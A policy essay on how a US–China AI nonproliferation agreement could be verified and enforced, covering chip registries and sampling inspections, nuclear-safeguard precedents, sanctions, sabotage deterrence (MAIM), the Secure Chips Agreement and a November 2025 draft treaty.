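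*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers several ways to build trust. Engineers from both countries could review an existing open design, but they might miss subtle flaws. For example, people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. A new joint design would be safer because each side would have to justify every choice to the other.

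If two blocs could not agree on a design, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Every message would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) separates the processor from the enclosure partly so that different parties can make them. The duplication might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the device's cost. The bigger difficulty is building a part to compare the two outputs that both blocs trust.

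A factory could also tamper with devices whose design is sound. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every 1,000 finished devices to compare it with the plans. If a factory had rigged 1,000 devices, the chance of picking at least one would be about 63%. If it had rigged ten, the chance would be 1%. These inspections protect fairly well against secret training, which needs many chips, but poorly against theft of a model, which may need only one compromised device.

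### Software and research

Software and research are harder to check than chips. Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 possible methods for enforcing a much stricter agreement, one that would halt research into making frontier AI more capable. These methods would also matter to a nonproliferation agreement that tried to control know-how, such as a way to train dangerous models more cheaply.

Research is hard to monitor because it can need very little equipment. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But developers still have to test many ideas in larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

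Scher favours automatic review at declared companies. An AI system would read the company's code and report to inspectors only whether it had found something forbidden. Inspectors would need to know that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Human auditors could also work on the premises, as resident inspectors have at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

Inspectors could also review large training runs for undeclared methods. A secret team might develop a method on a few hidden chips and then want to use it on a large, monitored cluster. The review could catch the team then, but would miss a team with enough chips of its own to avoid the monitored cluster.

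Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to detect secret projects. He estimates that probably thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for agencies to watch. Watching these researchers becomes less useful if AI systems take over the research. He acknowledges that agencies could also use this surveillance to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. A nonproliferation agreement that protected chips and weights could probably do without most of this surveillance.

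### What nuclear safeguards offer

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does something similar for nuclear material. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors measure samples, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the country's accounts.

The IAEA bases its inspection goals on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material ready for weapons use, inspectors aim to detect the loss of that amount within about a month.

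An AI agreement could define a "significant quantity" of chips. In the earlier examples, about 790 chips could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a year, so inspectors might aim to detect the loss of 800 chips well before a year had passed. Unlike the IAEA's quantities, that number would have to fall every year as training methods improved.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared material. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear work, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to test the dust for traces of enriched uranium.

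Hidden sites remain a problem. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA inspected Iran's secret nuclear work after an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further in principle. It lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, though no country has ever used this right.

Several parts of nuclear safeguards have no AI equivalent. Nuclear material can leave radioactive dust behind after it is removed, but chips leave no such trace. An inventory check also cannot reveal that a model was stolen, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays in place. A registry of chips is therefore a reasonable counterpart to a uranium inventory, but a registry of models could list only the copies that their holders declared.

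### Checking 100,000 chips by sample

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and lists the identity and location of each. Inspectors do not have to examine them all. They pick entries at random and ask to see those chips. If a share p of the chips is missing and the inspectors check n of them, then

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing. The chance that 300 checks all find nothing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% are missing, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The last row of the table allows for inspectors never checking the same chip twice, which makes a difference when they check a large share of the chips.

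| Missing chips | What someone could do with them | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | Train a 10²⁵ FLOP model in under ten months | About 300 |
| 100 (0.1%) | Train a 10²⁴ FLOP model in under ten months | About 3,000 |
| 8 (0.008%) | Run a stolen model | About 31,000 |

Checking a small sample of chips can therefore reveal that a country has diverted enough of them to train a large model, but detecting the loss of a single eight-chip server requires checking a very large sample.

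The calculation assumes that inspectors can freely choose which chips to check and that nobody can move chips to match their choices. If chips disappear eight at a time with their servers, inspectors should sample 300 servers instead of 300 chips, since checking all eight chips in one server tells them little more than checking one. A single missing chip also doesn't prove a violation if 1% of chips are normally away for repair, so operators should record each removal and keep broken chips until an inspector has seen them.

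### Chips that nobody declared

If the same country has another 50,000 chips that it never declared, the 95% figure doesn't cover them, because inspectors draw their sample only from the declared list. They could examine all 100,000 declared chips, find every one in place and still know nothing about the other 50,000.

To find undeclared chips, inspectors could add up the chips that factories produced, subtract exports and scrapped chips, and compare the result with the declarations. But a factory that makes a million working chips a year could hide 30,000 of them by falsely reporting just 3% as defective. That is enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days. Inspectors would therefore have to see the rejected chips destroyed, or check the factory's records against its purchases of memory.

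Such a comparison needs access to every factory that makes relevant chips, including the Chinese plants that supply Huawei. It also misses chips made before the registry began and chips smuggled in from elsewhere. To find those, governments would depend on informants, intelligence and signs of unusual electricity use. At the H100's rate of power use, 30,000 chips draw about 36 megawatts, which analysts might notice at one site but probably not if it were spread across ten. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

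### How much each side has to reveal

More thorough checks usually reveal more sensitive information. An inspector who counts chips also learns the size and location of a rival's computing reserves. In a crisis, that information could serve as a list of targets for sabotage. An inspector who reads training code can settle more questions, but may also learn the methods that the company most wants to protect.

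This conflict has stopped agreements before. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the United States rejected a verification proposal partly to protect companies' secrets, according to Wasil and colleagues. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in breach of the convention that defectors revealed.

Much of the research on AI verification tries to give inspectors an answer without the data behind it. A chip can prove that it is in Malaysia without giving the building's address, and a trusted data centre can confirm a training record without releasing the code. The methods that reveal the least tend to need the most development. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access for inspectors can make up for missing technology. A government in a hurry could therefore send inspectors now instead of waiting for better chips, but it would have to accept the same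 inspections at home.

Governments can also limit how much inspectors see. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from military sites and ordinary computing, so that inspectors have no reason to enter a building that also handles tax records or intelligence. Inspectors could record only the identities of the chips they choose, while the operator covers everything else.

Because the United States has far more AI computing power than China, equal inspection rights would open more American sites than Chinese ones to inspection. American officials may object to that, and Chinese officials may object that each visit to a Chinese site reveals a larger share of China's computing power. Allowing each side a fixed number of visits a year would limit what either could learn.

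A country can stop allowing inspections it has agreed to. Russia halted American inspections under New START, a successor to START I, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could send inspectors to confirm it. A dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could easily halt chip inspections too, so an agreement should also rely on checks that don't need the other country's permission, such as testing published models and comparing trade figures.

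## Responding to violations and to countries that stay outside

How a government can respond to a violation depends on who is responsible. It can use police, courts and licensing offices against its own companies. Against another member of the agreement, it has only the agreed procedure and whatever pressure it can apply. A country that never joined has not broken any promise, so members can only offer it benefits or threaten it.

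Penalties already vary widely between jurisdictions. In the United States, a wilful export control violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the Commerce Department can fine a company twice the value of the sale. California's SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. Members of an agreement would need roughly similar penalties, or developers could move risky work to the most lenient country.

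Even a large fine may not deter a company that expects to escape detection. Suppose an exporter would make $20 million on an illegal sale worth $100 million, and the fine is $200 million. On average, the sale is still profitable if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. The fine will barely deter a front company that plans to dissolve after the sale, so prosecutors have to find its owners.

An agreement should also specify when a government is responsible for a company's violation. Because no government can guarantee that every company will obey, a reasonable rule would hold the government responsible only if it failed to investigate within, say, 60 days or refused to act on good evidence. An honest government could then deal with a smuggler without a dispute with its rivals.

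### A breach from start to finish

A dispute between governments normally passes through five stages: allegation, clarification, finding, response and restoration. Scher and colleagues set out a procedure for disputes over AI in their November 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence.

The accusing government first notifies the accused government and the agreement's council. It may wait years to do so, because its best evidence may come from a spy it wants to protect or because it does not want to upset trade talks. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, several years after the tests began.

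Under the draft, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the allegation and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a deadline achieves little if the accused government gives a vague answer or stops attending meetings. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that Russia last met the United States in New START's joint commission in October 2021, 16 months before it suspended its participation in the treaty.

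Under the draft, an executive council decides whether a violation occurred. It initially has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. The council must also agree to any short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Majority voting also helped in Syria. After Russia used its UN veto in 2017 to end an investigation into who had used chemical weapons there, the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let their own organisation identify those responsible.

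The response can stall even after a clear finding of a violation. The IAEA cannot punish anyone and can only refer a case to the UN Security Council, where five countries have vetoes. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in August 2002, but the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years later. If AI training methods became three times as efficient each year, a delay that long would reduce the number of chips needed to train a model from 29,000 to about 250.

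A government that corrects a violation needs to know that the penalties will end. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying. AI violations are even harder to resolve, because a country can return diverted chips but cannot recall leaked weights. The best it can do is close the leak, accept more audits and help other countries repair their defences.

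The Iran nuclear deal had a useful way around vetoes, known as snapback. Any participant could start a 30-day countdown, after which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto therefore could not protect the accused country. An AI agreement could suspend chip shipments in the same way. The suspension should be easy to reverse, since an accuser may be wrong or dishonest. Some countries might also refuse to recognize it. When Britain, France and Germany used snapback in 2025, China and Russia refused to accept the result.

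### Choosing a response

| Response | When it starts to hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and prosecution at home | Months or years | A government may protect an important company |
| Suspended licences | Days | The buyer may find another supplier |
| Loss of chip supply | Months, since existing chips keep working | It fails if the target can make or smuggle chips |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Months or years | They also hurt the countries imposing them |
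| Matching withdrawal from the rule | At once | It can spread the danger further |
| Sabotage | At once, if it works | Retaliation, and the end of inspections |

The case of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, shows how powerful a supply ban can be. ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea, so in April 2018 Washington barred American companies from supplying it. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and the government lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and replace its leadership. The ban hurt the company far more quickly than a fine would have, but it also became a bargaining chip in negotiations with Beijing.

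If a country violates a ban on publishing dangerous weights, the injured party should keep observing the ban and suspend a different benefit, such as chip sales or early access to defensive tools. If a Chinese developer published a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen, an American release of a similar model would only give terrorists a second one. Withdrawing in response to a violation makes much more sense for a limit on missiles, because a country that stays bound may fall behind. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 partly for this reason.

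### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss sabotage mainly as a way to stop a rival state from seeking dominance through AI. A rival that built a superintelligence would have other countries at its mercy if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Other powers would therefore rather disable the project than wait, and a government that expects this has little reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

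The attacks could escalate in steps. Spies would first learn about the project, and hackers or insiders might then secretly sabotage its training. If that failed, a government could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally the building itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell ordinary AI services from a bid for dominance.

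They also doubt that a voluntary pause would hold, because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think a treaty needs a threat of force behind it.

Critics doubt that anyone would know when to carry out the threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. An AI project advances through many small improvements, and governments may disagree about which one is intolerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the proposal with a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted members of a moratorium to be willing to bomb a rogue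 data centre. Such enforcement assumes that AI progress has a stage outsiders can detect and interrupt in time.

The attacks may also be unreliable. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly made, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. An AI developer could similarly restart from a saved copy of its model at another data centre. Repeated attacks might still cause a long delay, though the developer would improve its defences after each one.

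The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that the scenario includes strikes on energy infrastructure, which civilians may also depend on. Force can also end inspections. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA the next month. Inspectors could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

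Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond to the charge that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) creates the danger of sabotage. They argue that powerful countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they feared for their survival, so it is better to make the threats predictable. This is a good answer to the charge, but it doesn't establish that the threats would deter anyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats escalation as a disadvantage of deterrence but accepts that an unrestrained race would also raise that risk. It expects deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to carry out.

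MAIM is of limited use for nonproliferation because an attack can interrupt a training run but cannot destroy every copy of a finished model, especially a copy that terrorists are running on a single hidden server.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes using trade instead of force. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries whose AI regulation met standards set by a new International AI Agency. The agency would monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres. He models the agreement on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets members export nuclear material and processing equipment only under IAEA safeguards.

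He would introduce it in four phases:

1. Chipmakers give each advanced chip an identity, and Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta report transfers to a registry.
2. Each buyer takes legal responsibility for the chips it receives, so the last recorded holder has to answer for any that disappear. Auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features. A chip might need a regularly renewed certificate to keep working, so suppliers could disable it after a diversion.
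4. Members stop selling large quantities of these chips to countries that do not meet the agency's standards.

The penalty for breaking the rules is losing access to the next generation of chips. Belfield thinks this would work because chips go out of date quickly and developers cannot stockpile future ones. A country could regain access by complying again. The restriction would be narrow, since he and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips.

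Belfield expects the agency to start with US allies and without China. He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip programmes and annoy large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and that it might antagonise China. He replies that American export controls already have these effects, whereas his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to qualify.

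That answer was stronger when Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024. The US government has since approved the sale of nearly 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies without requiring China to accept safeguards like those he proposed. A government has little reason to admit inspectors in return for chips it can already buy.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The draft by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China in charge from the start. Their executive council would set policy and appoint a director-general to run a technical body. In an emergency, the director-general could lower the training limits or widen the research ban immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

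The trade rules favour members:

| Goods | Sales between members | Sales to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole council agrees | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation |

The equipment rule is stricter because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones. Without the stricter rule, a country might join, build factories and then leave. Members could put more pressure on outsiders by refusing to rent them chips or to let them use models through an API.

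If there were "credible evidence" that any country was trying to build superintelligence, a member could take what the draft calls protective actions. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. That member would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate against an action that followed the rules.

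These conditions are sensible, but each government would judge the evidence for itself. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that inspectors never found. The council would review each protective action, but the United States or China could block criticism of its own attack. Many lawyers would also dispute the draft's reliance on self-defence under the UN Charter, because training a model is not an armed attack.

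A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that believes its supreme interests are at stake is unlikely to do this willingly. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest stronger measures, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. Each country would then have to trust the other not to use its switch in an unrelated crisis.

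### When China makes its own chips

Belfield assumes that the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea will keep control of the supply chain. He puts Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". The draft by Scher and colleagues also relies on a narrow supply chain, but it notes that China already makes some significant AI chips, so it would include China and monitor its factories.

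Growing Chinese chip production would therefore weaken Belfield's plan sooner. As a rough illustration, suppose China could buy 879,000 foreign chips a year and make 200,000. A ban on foreign sales would remove about 81% of its new supply. If China made a million a year, the same ban would remove 47%. Chinese chips may be slower, in which case the ban would remove a larger share of China's new computing power, but that share would still fall as Chinese production grew.

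China could also supply countries that the supplier club had excluded. A 10²⁵ FLOP training run takes about 2,900 chips for 100 days, or under 1.5% of an annual output of 200,000. If the Chinese chips were half as fast, it would still take under 3%. A club without China can therefore punish a third country only while China has few chips to spare or chooses not to sell them.

China's membership would solve this problem, but its chip factories would make it easier for China to leave the agreement, because it could replace its chips afterwards without foreign help. The draft therefore lets the council limit annual chip production. China would probably object to a limit on its factories unless the same limit applied to TSMC's.

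Taiwan also needs a special arrangement, since China would not accept it as a state member. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States, although it is not a party to the NPT. Inspectors could enter its chip factories on similar terms.

### The nuclear bargain and its breaches

Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But three of those nine, India, Pakistan and Israel, built theirs without ever joining.

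India also received much of the reward without joining the treaty. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at Washington's urging, allowed its members to sell India civilian nuclear technology. India did place some reactors under inspection and continued its pause in nuclear testing. Still, other countries could see that an important enough holdout might eventually get an exception. Selling advanced chips to a country that has refused an AI agreement would have the same effect.

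North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations, and when they asked to see two more sites, it announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in January 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, which hurt the country but did not make it give up its weapons.

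The treaty let North Korea keep the reactor and expertise it had acquired as a member. An AI agreement should therefore require the return or shutdown of chips supplied under it, as the draft does. A supplier could enforce this more reliably by issuing chip licences that expire than by asking for the chips back.

The network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is a closer parallel to the leak of a model. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company where he worked in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying Malaysian-made parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and foreign investigators never got to question him directly.

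Pakistan was outside the NPT, but many of Khan's suppliers worked in countries that had joined the treaty without controlling what every workshop made. Investigators later found weapon designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network, and could not be sure who else had copies. Members of an AI agreement would face the same uncertainty after any theft of weights, which is a reason to punish brokers and hosting companies as well as the original thief. The agreement would also need to require members to let foreign investigators question suspects, since a government may want to hide its own part in a leak.

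### An offer to middle powers

An agreement between the US and China would not hold for long if other countries continued AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps two years before the next developer caught up. Threatening every holdout would take a lot of resources, so the members need an offer that most governments would rather accept. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons both attract members partly by helping with peaceful uses.

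The offer should start with reliable access to models. Members could promise that hospitals, universities and cyber defence agencies in every participating country would keep access to the best hosted models, and that no government would cut them off without a finding and 90 days' notice. Anthropic's foreign customers had no such protection in June 2026. The promise would need an emergency exception, but the exception should expire unless the council renewed it.

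Providing computing capacity would cost more. At $35,000 per chip, 1,000 advanced chips for each of 50 countries would cost about $1.75 billion, before buildings and electricity. A country could use its share to adapt models to its own languages and run public services. But it could also use the 1,000 chips to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about nine and a half months. Because the members would be supplying the means to break the rules, they would have to make inspections a condition of receiving the chips.

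Giving other countries a voice in the rules would cost almost no money, but it may be the hardest part for the two leading powers to accept. The draft lets the council invite other countries to its discussions but gives them no vote. An alternative is the IAEA's 35-member board, where 13 countries hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology and 22 are elected for two years. A similar AI board could include the main chip suppliers, the countries with leading developers and elected members from each region. It could decide who receives chips and whether a member has broken the rules. A larger board might be slower and leak more secrets, so a small technical group could handle confidential evidence.

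### Would two powers fix their lead in place?

Many governments would suspect that the United States and China wanted to stop everyone else from catching up. The NPT has faced the same complaint for decades, because five countries kept their weapons and disarmed much more slowly than others had hoped. Belfield admits that his agreement could look like another unfair division between those allowed to have a technology and those denied it.

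Critics have good grounds to be suspicious of the November 2025 draft. Its council can amend the agreement by consensus, so the two founding members could change everyone's obligations without asking the other members. Those members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore them.

Scher and colleagues have one strong reply, which is that their training limits would also bind the United States and China. They even list the loss of the American lead among their plan's drawbacks. This makes the draft fairer than the NPT in one respect, since the leading powers could not keep building stronger models. But they could still use the powerful models they already had, so they would keep much of their advantage.

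Supporters of a narrower nonproliferation agreement could not give that reply, because the United States and China would continue to develop their best closed models while denying the weights to everyone else. Supporters could argue that poorer countries would also benefit from preventing an AI-assisted pandemic, since they would be among its victims. That is true, but it justifies withholding only models that could help cause a pandemic, not equally powerful models whose main use is designing factories or translating textbooks.

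The rules would be easier to defend if they covered specific dangerous abilities and applied the same security requirements and inspections to American and Chinese developers as to everyone else. Each restriction could expire after three years unless a majority of the board, including a majority of its elected members, renewed it. Brazil or India could then help end a restriction that no longer protected anyone.
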